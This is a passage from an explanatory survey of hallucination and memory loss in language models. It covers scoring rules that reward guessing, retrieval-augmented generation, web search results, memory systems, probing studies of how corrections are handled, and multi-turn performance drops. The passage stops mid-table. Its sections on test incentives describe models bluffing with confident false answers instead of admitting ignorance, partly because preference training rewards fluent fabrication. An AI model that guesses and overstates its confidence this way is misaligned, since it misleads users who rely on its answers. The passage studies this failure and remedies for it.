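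A finished product need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that cannot, because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system is rule-based and has the rigidity described above. The theorems also apply only to models that imitate their training text closely, and the further training developers do before release can make them imitate it less closely. GPT-4's probabilities, for example, matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after further training. A developer could therefore teach a model to abstain when it lacks the fact.

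### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how developers score their models. Most tests measure the share of correct answers, so "I don't know" scores zero, just like a wrong answer.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 50 of the 100 questions on a test, and its best guess on each of the others has a 20% chance of being right. If it abstains on those 50, it gets 50 right and none wrong. If it guesses, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong on average. A ranking by accuracy would put the guessing model ten points ahead, despite its 40 false answers.

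Now subtract $L$ points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is more than zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a one-point penalty, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a three-point penalty, only if it is more than 75% likely. In the example, a one-point penalty would leave the model that guesses with 20 points and the one that abstains with 50.

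Two of OpenAI's own models show the same reversal. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025), a summary for general readers, compares them on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini almost never abstained, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model has the higher accuracy, but a penalty of one twentieth of a point per wrong answer would put the newer one ahead.

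Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses graded scores, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Test scoring may not be the only thing that rewards bluffing. Developers often train models on human preferences between replies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this training rewards plausible fabrication because people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Kalai and colleagues, however, cite evidence that such training reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The two claims are compatible, because a person comparing replies can often recognise a popular myth but is unlikely to notice a wrong birthday.

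As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question in existing tests, for example that a wrong answer loses one point. They call this an open rubric. The 2026 paper tests whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table shows the results for four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with no scoring rule in the question. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report with and without a one-point penalty.

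| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with agreement check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty above zero. Scores also improved at zero, but there the instructions told the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The higher accuracy at zero comes from that change and not from the stated rule alone.

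The experiment also shows that models do not always follow a stated rule. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The title of a 2026 paper on stated scoring rules in open models, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, makes the same distinction. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that ordinary users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, and that sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

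Kalai and colleagues proved mathematically that guessing raises accuracy, but they did not train a model under each kind of scoring and compare the results. Developers can also resist the incentive to guess, as OpenAI did when it released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models that earned a partial reward during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the view that rewards affect how much models guess, at least when the rewards are applied directly to the model.

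### Errors that arise while a model writes

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from genuine text, but when it writes a reply, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, which may be wrong. If a reply wrongly begins "Yes, we have a terrace", the next words will probably describe the terrace, because a description fits that beginning better than a retraction. Dziri and colleagues suspected that this mismatch between training and use, known as exposure bias, contributed to the amplification they found.

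Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, looked for the same effect across the turns of a conversation. Their test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions after each opening question. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge searches the web to check that the source exists, and reads it to check that it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In programming, the whole reply counts as a hallucination if its code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

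In the legal, research and medical conversations, the hallucination rate rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they found the same false references in later replies. But only 34 of the 166 incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first replies about research came up again (20%), and only 10 of 256 did for Claude Opus 4.5 (4%). A model might also repeat a false reference because it would have produced it anyway. And the follow-up questions may have been harder, since they tended to ask for more detail. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace the first reply with a correct one and see whether the later replies improve.

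In programming conversations, the hallucination rate fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations start with a broad request, such as building a program, and narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model less opportunity to make things up. So the number of turns alone does not determine the rate.

There is even less evidence that random sampling makes models invent things. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they have 69% and 31%, and at 0 the model always picks the first. Lowering the temperature therefore makes an error less likely when the first token is true but more likely when it is false, and at 0 the model makes that error every time.

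These effects seem to cancel out in practice. Fan and colleagues ran the open model GLM-4.7 at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1, and measured average hallucination rates of 77.1%, 77.2% and 77.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at 1. These are only two models, but the results suggest that sampling mostly affects which falsehood a user sees. This is also why asking a model twice helps, since a model without a firm answer will often give two different ones.

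### Giving the model something to read

If missing facts are the cause, a system can look them up. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, searches a collection of documents before each reply and adds what it finds to the model's input. Researchers first developed it for answering single questions. Shuster and colleagues at Facebook adapted it to conversation, where the search must draw on several turns of chat.

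One network turns each passage of Wikipedia into a list of numbers in advance, and another turns the conversation so far into a similar list. The program scores each passage's similarity to the conversation by multiplying their lists element by element and adding up the results. It retrieves the highest-scoring passages, usually five. The chat model, here a 400-million-parameter network called BART, then writes a reply from the conversation and these passages.

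The designs differ in how they combine the passages. RAG-Sequence works out the probability of a whole reply for each passage $z$ separately and then averages, while RAG-Token averages anew for every token:

$$p_{\text{Seq}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \prod_{l} p(y_l \mid x, z, y_{<l}), \qquad p_{\text{Tok}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{l} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_l \mid x, z, y_{<l})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $y_l$ is the token at position $l$ of the reply, and $y_{<l}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Suppose the search finds two equally relevant passages, one about a restaurant that opened in Leeds in 1990 and one about a restaurant that opened in York in 2005. If the model copies faithfully from whichever passage it has, RAG-Sequence can never produce "opened in Leeds in 2005". RAG-Token gives "Leeds" a probability of ½ and then "2005" a probability of ½, so it produces this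 false mixture a quarter of the time.

Shuster and colleagues had researchers from their own laboratory rate 100 replies from each system, on Wizard of Wikipedia topics that were not in the training data. The raters marked a reply as a hallucination if any part of it was factually wrong. FiD-RAG, the last design in the table, lets the model use all the passages at once.

| System | Passages | Hallucination | Engaging | Consistent |
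|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | none | 68.2% | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% | 80.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% | 90.1% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 87.6% |

Without retrieval, BART wrote that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, the systems gave the correct year, 1977. The drop in hallucination from 68.2% to 7.9% is far too large to be due to chance, although the raters were colleagues of the people who built the systems. The 68.2% is close to the 68.5% that Dziri and colleagues found for DoHA, which also builds on BART, but the two studies define hallucination differently.

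FiD-RAG's hallucination rate rose from 7.9% with 5 passages to 19.8% with 25. Mixing facts from different passages could explain this, and also why RAG-Token did worse than RAG-Sequence. But this explanation is incomplete, because FiD-RAG can also mix facts when given five passages, and with five it had the lowest rate of all.

Retrieval also tended to make replies less engaging. Raters found 85.5% of BART's replies engaging without retrieval, but only 78.0% of FiD-RAG's and 71.2% of RAG-Sequence's. Shuster and colleagues call these drops slight and attribute them to replies that stick too closely to the retrieved text. One variant, which searches separately for each turn of the conversation, scored 85.0% for engagingness but had a hallucination rate of 21.0%.

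A retrieved passage can also be out of date. FiD-RAG described Henry as the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but not when they published. As with the restaurant's old closing time, the reply was faithful to its source but false.

### Web search in current models

HalluHard tested much stronger models on much harder questions, and its results for retrieval were less favorable. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0%, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning had 53.8%. With web search, Claude's rate fell to 30.2%, the lowest of any configuration, and GPT-5.2's fell to 38.2%.

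| Configuration | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Search helped most with research and medicine. It did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Claude in programming, where hallucination rates rose slightly.

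On the research questions, Claude and GPT-5.2 usually cited a real paper when they could search, but they still often attributed something to it that it does not contain. Claude's citations failed the check for a real, correctly described source in 38.6% of cases without search and 7.0% with it, while its claims went beyond what the source supports in 83.9% and 29.5% of cases. For GPT-5.2, wrong sources fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. Part of the remaining problem may therefore be a lack of access, which developers can fix.

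The questions behind these rates were deliberately difficult, and the instructions required detailed claims with exact citations. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source supports only part of it, even when the rest is true. The rates therefore do not mean that a third of what current models write is false. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported the content, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

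In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared obscure facts with invented ones. Models often abstained when asked about a painting or paper that does not exist, but tended to guess about real ones that few people have heard of. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure work leaves enough traces in the training text to give a guess some chance of being right. This fits the argument that scoring rewards guessing. Search cannot remove that incentive, because a model that finds nothing useful still gains by guessing if the test has no penalty for errors.

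The newest models in HalluHard date from December 2025. Newer models did better on the test. Without reasoning or search, GPT-5 had an average hallucination rate of 71.8%, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, had one of 58.8%. But a model with more knowledge does not necessarily guess less. On AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from spring 2026 showed more knowledge than competing models, yet it gave wrong answers more often and was less likely to say it didn't know.

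## How does a neural model lose what was said earlier?

A customer asks a restaurant's system for a table for two on Friday. A few turns later, she changes the day to Saturday, and then asks about parking and the menu. The system then confirms a table for Friday, or asks her which day she wants.

Such a mistake can arise in three ways. The correction may have dropped out of the text the model receives. It may still be there but have no effect on the reply. Or the model may process both days correctly as text and then base its reply on "Friday". These cases look much alike to the customer, but a longer context window helps only in the first.

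### Text that no longer fits

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software around the model has to leave something out, usually the oldest turns. If a user asks for Friday and later corrects the day, plain truncation removes the request before the correction, so the system is more likely to ask for the day again than to confirm Friday. It can still confirm Friday if an old summary mentions that day and the correction is gone.

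Conversations quickly outgrew the context windows of early chatbots. Google's Meena (2020) and Blender both had windows of 128 tokens. For *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) paid workers to chat in up to five sessions, pretending that hours or days had passed between them. The conversations averaged 1,614 tokens, so Blender's window could hold about 8% of an average one.

Xu and colleagues then trained Blender on these conversations and tried several remedies, including a longer window of 1,024 tokens and a summary memory. For the summary memory, a second network processes each new turn and writes either a short note about it or nothing. The chatbot searches these notes before each reply, as Shuster and colleagues' systems searched Wikipedia. Workers chatted with each version as if in a fifth session and marked the replies that referred to their own earlier topics.

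The original Blender referred to an earlier topic in 14.5% of its replies. Training on the new conversations raised this to 21.8% with the old 128-token window and 22.5% with the longer one, so lengthening the window made almost no difference by itself. With one version of the summary memory, the share was 33.8%. The workers' marks show whether a reply referred to an earlier topic, but not whether the reference was correct.

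### Summaries and stored notes today

A single booking conversation fits easily into a current model's context window. A year of daily conversations with an assistant may not, and sending all of them with each message is expensive. Many products therefore still store notes and search them.

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie et al., 2026) compares several memory systems. In Mem0, a language model extracts short facts from the conversation and compares them with the stored ones, which it can update or remove. If a user says "Actually, make it Saturday", the note that says Friday should change. When a message comes in, the program retrieves the notes most similar to it. Letta keeps a small set of editable notes permanently in the model's input and the rest in a searchable archive. HippoRAG 2 builds a network of people, things and relations and uses it to find the original passages, which it returns word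 for word.

Researchers often test these systems on *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 500 questions about a user's past chats. The chat history is about 115,000 tokens long in the shorter version and about 1.5 million in the longer one. Users tend to reveal facts in passing, for example by asking about car insurance rather than announcing that they have bought a car. Some questions require combining several sessions or working out dates, and others have no answer in the history, so the system should say that it doesn't know. In the group called knowledge updates, the user's information changes along the way, as in the Friday booking.

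In 2024, GPT-4o correctly answered 87.0% of the questions when it received only the sessions with the evidence, but 60.6% when it received the whole of the shorter history. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison with newer models and eleven memory systems. It also tested plain search, which cuts the original history into chunks and retrieves the most relevant ones.

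| What the model receives | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| Whole history | 68.4% | 84.0% |
| Plain search, one round | 77.6% | 82.0% |
| Plain search, two rounds | 81.4% | 90.0% |
| Eleven memory systems | 58.8% to 79.4% | 63.0% to 84.0% |
| Only the evidence | 84.6% | 92.8% |

Two rounds of plain search beat all eleven memory systems with both models. He et al. ran some of the Luna tests on only 100 histories, so differences of a few points in that column may be due to chance. But the table gives little reason to think that rewriting a conversation into notes preserves it better than keeping the original words.

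He and colleagues traced sampled facts from the conversations into the stored notes to see where they were lost. PlugMem kept 79.6% of the facts intact and lost the rest partly or wholly. MemoryOS kept 98.4% intact but still did worse than plain search on the test, because a stored fact can be hard to find. The software may split it across several notes, mix it with unrelated details, or reword it so that it no longer resembles the question.

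The scores depend heavily on the set-up. Goel and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, but with reasoning turned off and a cap on the amount of history in the input. It answered 51.0% of the questions correctly using only the most recent history. With a memory system, it answered between 54.6% (Letta) and 73.2%, so here the notes did help. In *MemStrata* (2026), a version of Letta with a different model and a much larger allowance of retrieved text scored 87.6%. The paper's own memory system, also called MemStrata, answered 463 of the 500 questions correctly (92.6%), including 73 of the 78 on knowledge updates. A good current system can therefore recover most changed facts when asked about them directly.

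### Text that is there but goes unused

Researchers suspected early on that neural chatbots made little use of the conversation history. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) tested this by damaging the history in ten ways and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Five of these affected whole utterances: shuffling them, reversing their order, dropping the first, dropping the last, or keeping only the last. The other five affected the words within every utterance: shuffling them, reversing their order, removing 30% of them, removing all the verbs, or removing all the nouns.

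The measure was perplexity, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the reply that a person actually wrote:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the history and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the tokens of the reply. A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. If damaging $x$ barely raises the perplexity, the model's predictions barely depended on what the damage destroyed.

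Sankar and colleagues trained three small networks on each of four datasets. DailyDialog and Persona Chat contain everyday conversation. In MutualFriends, two speakers work out which friend they have in common, and bAbI contains artificial restaurant bookings. The table shows the results for the transformer, the type of network used in today's language models.

| Dataset | Perplexity, intact history | Only last utterance | Utterances shuffled | Words shuffled | Nouns removed |
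|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 28.73 | +3.28 | +0.82 | +0.15 | +2.60 |
| Persona Chat | 40.78 | +1.90 | +1.22 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| MutualFriends | 10.63 | +20.11 | +1.06 | +0.07 | +1.50 |
| bAbI | 1.07 | +4.06 | +0.38 | 0.00 | +0.37 |

Shuffling the words inside every utterance had almost no effect. In one DailyDialog example, a customer looks for a silk coat and a shop assistant shows her some. An LSTM, an older type of network, continued with "How much is it?" whether the words were in order or scrambled.

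The models in the table may still have used the history, because shuffled text contains the words "table", "Friday" and "Saturday", and a model can use them as an unordered list. The transformer seems to have done so on DailyDialog, where removing the nouns raised its perplexity about 17 times as much as shuffling all the words did. A model that uses the history this way would have trouble telling "Saturday instead of Friday" from "Friday instead of Saturday".

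Perplexity is also an average over every word in the replies, and most of these words do not depend on anything said earlier. Suppose one word in 200 depends on an earlier remark, and losing the remark makes that word ten times less likely. Perplexity would then rise by a factor of $10^{1/200}$, or about 1.2%, taking the DailyDialog figure from 28.7 to about 29. So small a change would be hard to notice in a table of averages, even if the affected word was the day of the booking.

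In some conversations, moreover, a good reply needs little history. "How much is it?" is a sensible reply to almost any remark by a shop assistant. But on MutualFriends, where the speakers have to combine clues from several turns, keeping only the last utterance nearly tripled the transformer's perplexity. On bAbI, putting the utterances out of order raised the LSTM's perplexity from 1.28 to about 45. Sankar and colleagues showed that these networks made little use of word order and used earlier turns much more on some tasks than on others.

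Actual replies give more direct evidence. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CDCONV*, examined 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO. Each conversation had about 30 turns and roughly one contradiction, and 54% of the contradictions were with something said earlier in the conversation. The researchers then generated conversations of only two turns, too short for truncation to matter. When the user's second message was a few characters long, the chatbots contradicted the earlier conversation in 3% to 4% of cases. When the message asked about something the user had just said, EVA contradicted the earlier conversation in 62% of cases and PLATO in 43%. In one example, the user says that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, and the chatbot agrees that they are beautiful and calls autumn its lucky season. The user then asks if it knows when they bloom, and it says no.

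Current models are much better at this, but the position of a remark still matters. *MemOps* (2026) compares answers when the relevant passages are right next to the question and when they are inside a long conversation. Gemini-3-Flash was 84.8% accurate in the first case and 66.3% in the second. The evidence was in the input both times, so the difference must come from how the model used it.

A model can also answer a direct question about a fact correctly and still leave that fact out of an ordinary reply. *MemUse* (2026) reports on a four-month trial with 40 users and collects 72 moments in which a user alluded to something from an earlier session. One system correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about these items but used the relevant fact in only 7.9% of its conversational replies. Tests such as LongMemEval, which rely on direct questions, cannot detect this failure. In the same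 trial, accuracy on direct questions ranged from 19.7% to 70.1% depending on the type of memory, and user satisfaction did not change.

### Old values that survive a correction

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) looked inside models to see what happens to a value such as "Friday" after the user replaces it. They used eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and two collections of task-oriented conversations, MultiWOZ and SGD. The models kept no explicit dialogue state. From the conversation, each model generated a database query, which names a domain such as "restaurant" and then lists slots with their values.

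A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token in its input, and later tokens can draw on those numbers through a mechanism called attention. Dokme and Heck trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover a value from the numbers at a single position. At the words where the user had stated the value, the probes recovered it in 96.1% to 99.3% of 3,255 cases, depending on the model. Three turns later, at the last position before the model writes its query, they recovered it in only 18.2% to 31.3% of the same cases.

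The high figure is partly to be expected, because the probe examines the position of the word itself. The low figure is less of a concern because the model has not yet written the slot's name at that position. When Dokme and Heck supplied the name, as in "restaurant; area:", the probes recovered the value in 61.8% to 94.2% of cases. Probes could also detect fairly well, before the query began, which slots were in use. The models therefore seem to have had a rough outline of the request ready and to have retrieved each value from the earlier text when they reached its slot.

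Dokme and Heck describe the process as *append, select, deploy*. When a customer changes Friday to Saturday, a frame-based system overwrites the day slot and no longer stores Friday. A language model of this kind can only append, because the numbers it computes at "Friday" depend only on the text up to that word and later text can't change them. In 304 cases from SGD in which a user changed a value, a probe choosing between the old and new values identified the old one at its original position in 87% to 90% of cases and the new one at its own position in 89% to 94%.

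The model then has to select the value that currently applies. Probes applied just before the query identified this value 48% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The larger models did clearly better than the probes, but most of the small ones did not. Dokme and Heck wrote pairs of conversations that contained the same two values and differed only in a final remark that settled which was valid, so a model that always chose the same value would never get both right. Qwen-7B chose correctly in both conversations for 2.7% of the pairs, and Llama-70B for 72.1%. The larger models must therefore hold the information in some form that the probes missed.

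Finally, the model has to include the selected value in the query. It can select Saturday over Friday and still write a query with no day in it.

### Hiding the old remark from the model

A probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. Dokme and Heck tested whether it does by masking parts of the conversation so that later positions could not draw on them. Masking the place where the user had stated a value reduced the share of correct values from 47–61% to 20–24%. Masking other stretches of the same length changed that share by less than one percentage point.

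They then compared the same remark before and after it had lost its validity. Each of 214 pairs of conversations had a value $v_1$ at the same position, and only the closing remark determined whether $v_1$ still applied or $v_2$ had replaced it. The measure was how strongly the model favoured $v_1$:

$$z = \log P(v_1) - \log P(v_2)$$

Masking the mention of $v_1$ lowered $z$ by an average of 14.66 when the value was current and 6.31 when it was out of date. A correction therefore weakened the influence of the old remark but did not remove it. A drop of 6.31 still changes the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 550. That drop does not by itself show that the models got the day wrong, because hiding the only mention of a word is bound to make that word less likely.

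The models also favored the correction less as the conversation went on. Immediately after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. In the restaurant example, the customer asks about the parking and the menu during those turns.

The most direct evidence comes from errors that the models made on their own in simulated conversations. Dokme and Heck took cases in which a model had put an outdated value into its query, masked the old remark containing that value, and ran the model again. This corrected 17 of 28 errors by Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 by Llama-8B, while masking unrelated or random text corrected only 7% to 11%. So the old remark caused many of these errors, though in more than half of Llama-8B's cases something else was also wrong.

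Besides using outdated values, the models often left a requirement out of the query altogether. Dokme and Heck sorted 687 such omissions by Qwen-7B. In 230, the probe found no sign that the slot was in use. In 38, the slot was in use but the model favoured a wrong value. In 197, the slot was in use and the model did not favour a wrong value. The remaining 222 were unclear. When they added only the name of the missing slot and let the model continue, it filled in the right value in 93.4% of the 197 cases where it had not favoured a wrong value, but in only 13.2% of the 38 where it had.

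### A controller that corrects the query

Dokme and Heck used these findings to build a controller that edits the model's query before it reaches the database. A probe estimates the probability that the user has specified each slot. The controller adds a missing slot if its probability is above 0.7. It removes a slot from the query if the probability is below 0.5, unless the user's own words still support it.

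Hand-written rules search the user's messages for the latest explicit statement of each value. They replace a value already in the query only if the user gives a newer one and uses a phrase that signals a change. "Actually, make it Saturday" would probably qualify, but a vaguer remark such as "My sister only arrives on Saturday" would not.

The test used five of the models, with 1,000 simulated customers each. The table compares the average results for the controller with those for two ways of writing out the full dialogue state before every query.

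| Method | Query exactly right | Task completed | Correct queries left correct | Wrong queries repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 27.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Same model writes out the state, with ten examples | 39.3% | 36.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Separately trained tracker writes out the state | 54.9% | 37.2% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| Controller | 62.1% | 37.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
| Query built from the true state | 98.3% | 42.3% | not applicable | not applicable |

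The controller nearly doubled the share of exactly correct queries and rarely damaged one that was already right. It also needs no extra text from the language model. Task completion rose less, by about ten percentage points, and the separately trained tracker matched that gain. Even queries built from the true state led to success in only 42.3% of conversations, so most of the remaining failures had causes other than a lost requirement.

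The controller is also weakest at the problem in the restaurant example, choosing between an old value and a new one. It restored 83.3% of the requirements that the model had resolved but left out of the query, but only 13.1% of those for which the model favoured a wrong value. Most of its benefit therefore seems to come from restoring omitted requirements.

The simulated customers spoke in fixed templates, which are easier for hand-written rules to process than ordinary speech. When GPT-4o-mini reworded their messages, the gain in completed tasks stayed at ten points. On 911 conversations written by people, the controller raised the share of exactly correct queries by 15.8 points, about half the gain with simulated customers. This test replayed finished conversations, so it could not show whether more people would have got what they wanted. The controller has also been tested only on MultiWOZ,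 in conversations that each covered one domain at a time.

### Corrections in stronger models

All eight models in that study are open models from 2024 and 2025, and they had to write the query without reasoning first. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested stronger models in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* and found that simple corrections did little harm. When the user revised two details, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 97% on mathematical word problems, from 80% to 77% on database queries and from 65% to 61% on search questions, but rose from 86% to 90% on programming tasks. With 50 to 200 problems per test, differences this small may be due to chance. When asked after each turn what the user currently wanted, GPT-5.1 was right 96% of the time after two revisions, but only 82% after the user had switched tasks twice.

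Corrections are harder when they are implicit or when many accumulate. *STALE* (2026) is a test in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without mentioning it, as when the customer with a Friday booking says that her sister will only arrive on Saturday. When Goel and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model passed 69.8% of the checks with the conversation history in its input and 36.4% to 56.5% with a memory system. Stored notes may make this harder because a search for the booking finds the note about Friday, but nothing links that note to the sister's arrival.

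*MemTrace* (2026) measures accuracy as a history grows. With the history in its input, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 66.0% to 39.7% on questions about what is true now, and from 59.6% to 47.1% on questions about what used to be true. GPT-5-nano shows the same pattern. The larger drop for current facts suggests that older values also interfere, since length alone should lower accuracy about equally on both kinds of question. However, the two sets of questions may differ in other respects.

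Goel and colleagues also tested whether a change carries over to facts that depend on it. If the customer has ordered a taxi for the evening of her table booking and then moves the booking to Saturday, the system should give only Saturday as the day of the taxi. No system did this in more than 3.66% of cases, and the figure was 0.61% when the model's input included the history. The test was strict, since an answer that gave both the old and the new version counted as a failure.

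### What "forgetting" means when the text is still there

When a frame-based system forgets a value, the value is missing from its slot, and a developer can check the slot to confirm this. A neural model with the whole conversation in its input still has every earlier remark, but for each reply it has to find the relevant one and establish whether it still applies. It can succeed in one turn and fail in the next, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular reply used a detail correctly than whether the model "remembers" it.

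To narrow down the cause, a developer can first check whether the correction is in the model's input. If it is, the developer can then ask the model which day the customer wants. A correct answer suggests that the model failed to use the correction when it wrote the original reply, and restating the current request near the end of the input may help. Tack and colleagues did this for GPT-5.5 at every turn of conversations in which the user switched tasks. Accuracy on database queries rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the user stated the whole request in one message.

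If the model answers "Friday", the old remark may be interfering. Masking such remarks corrected many of the errors that Dokme and Heck examined, but they knew from the annotations which remarks were out of date. A deployed system would first have to work that out from the conversation, which is what the model failed to do.

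## How much do current models lose over a conversation?

People often make a request in pieces. Someone planning a dinner may ask for a restaurant on Friday, then say that six people are coming, and only later mention that one of them is vegan. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same tasks either whole or in pieces to measure how much splitting a request lowers their performance.

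### One instruction in five forms

Laban and colleagues split instructions from existing tests into pieces they call shards. In one school maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, and the value of the house rises by 150%. The model has to work out his profit, which is $70,000 because the house is now worth $200,000 and has cost him $130,000. In the sharded version, the user first says that a friend has sold his home and asks how much profit he made, then gives the price, the repairs and the rise in value in separate messages.

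A language model did the splitting and reworded the pieces. The researchers dropped any instruction on which models scored less than 80% of their original score when they got all the pieces in a single message. They also checked the remaining ones by hand. This left 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks, which they presented in up to five ways:

- *Full*: the model gets the original instruction in one message.
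- *Concat*: the model gets all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- *Sharded*: the user reveals at most one piece per message, and the model replies each time.
- *Recap*: after a sharded conversation, the user restates all the pieces in one more message.
- *Snowball*: each message adds a new piece and repeats all the earlier ones.

In most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction, chose which piece to reveal next and worded it to fit the conversation, so it could respond to the model's questions with the relevant piece. The software scored every attempted answer and kept the best score. A model therefore had up to five chances in a five-turn sharded conversation, but only one in the full and concat conditions. The researchers did not tell the models that information would arrive in pieces.

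"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ran every instruction ten times in each of the full, concat and sharded conditions, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. It tested recap and snowball on only two models.

### Average, aptitude and unreliability

The ten runs differ because the model picks its words partly at random. From their scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$, each between 0 and 100, Laban and colleagues calculate three measures:

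$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

$P$ is the average performance, $A$ (aptitude) is the score of a good run, and $U$ (unreliability) is the difference in score between a good run and a bad one.

Suppose a model writes a caption for a table ten times from the full instruction and scores 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95 and 95. Its average is 90, its aptitude is 95 and its unreliability is 95 − 85 = 10. When it receives the same instruction in pieces, it scores 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90. Its average is then 60, its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 90 − 20 = 70. The average falls by a third, although a good run is almost as good as before.

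Many of the tasks are pass or fail, so each run scores either 0 or 100. A model that solves a problem in six runs out of ten averages 60 on that problem, and its unreliability is 100. A model that always solves six problems out of ten and never solves the other four also averages 60, but its unreliability is 0. The measure separates problems a model cannot solve from problems it solves only sometimes.

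### The 39% drop

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. The table gives the average scores of two of the strongest models.

| Task | What the model writes | GPT-4.1, full | GPT-4.1, sharded | Gemini 2.5 Pro, full | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
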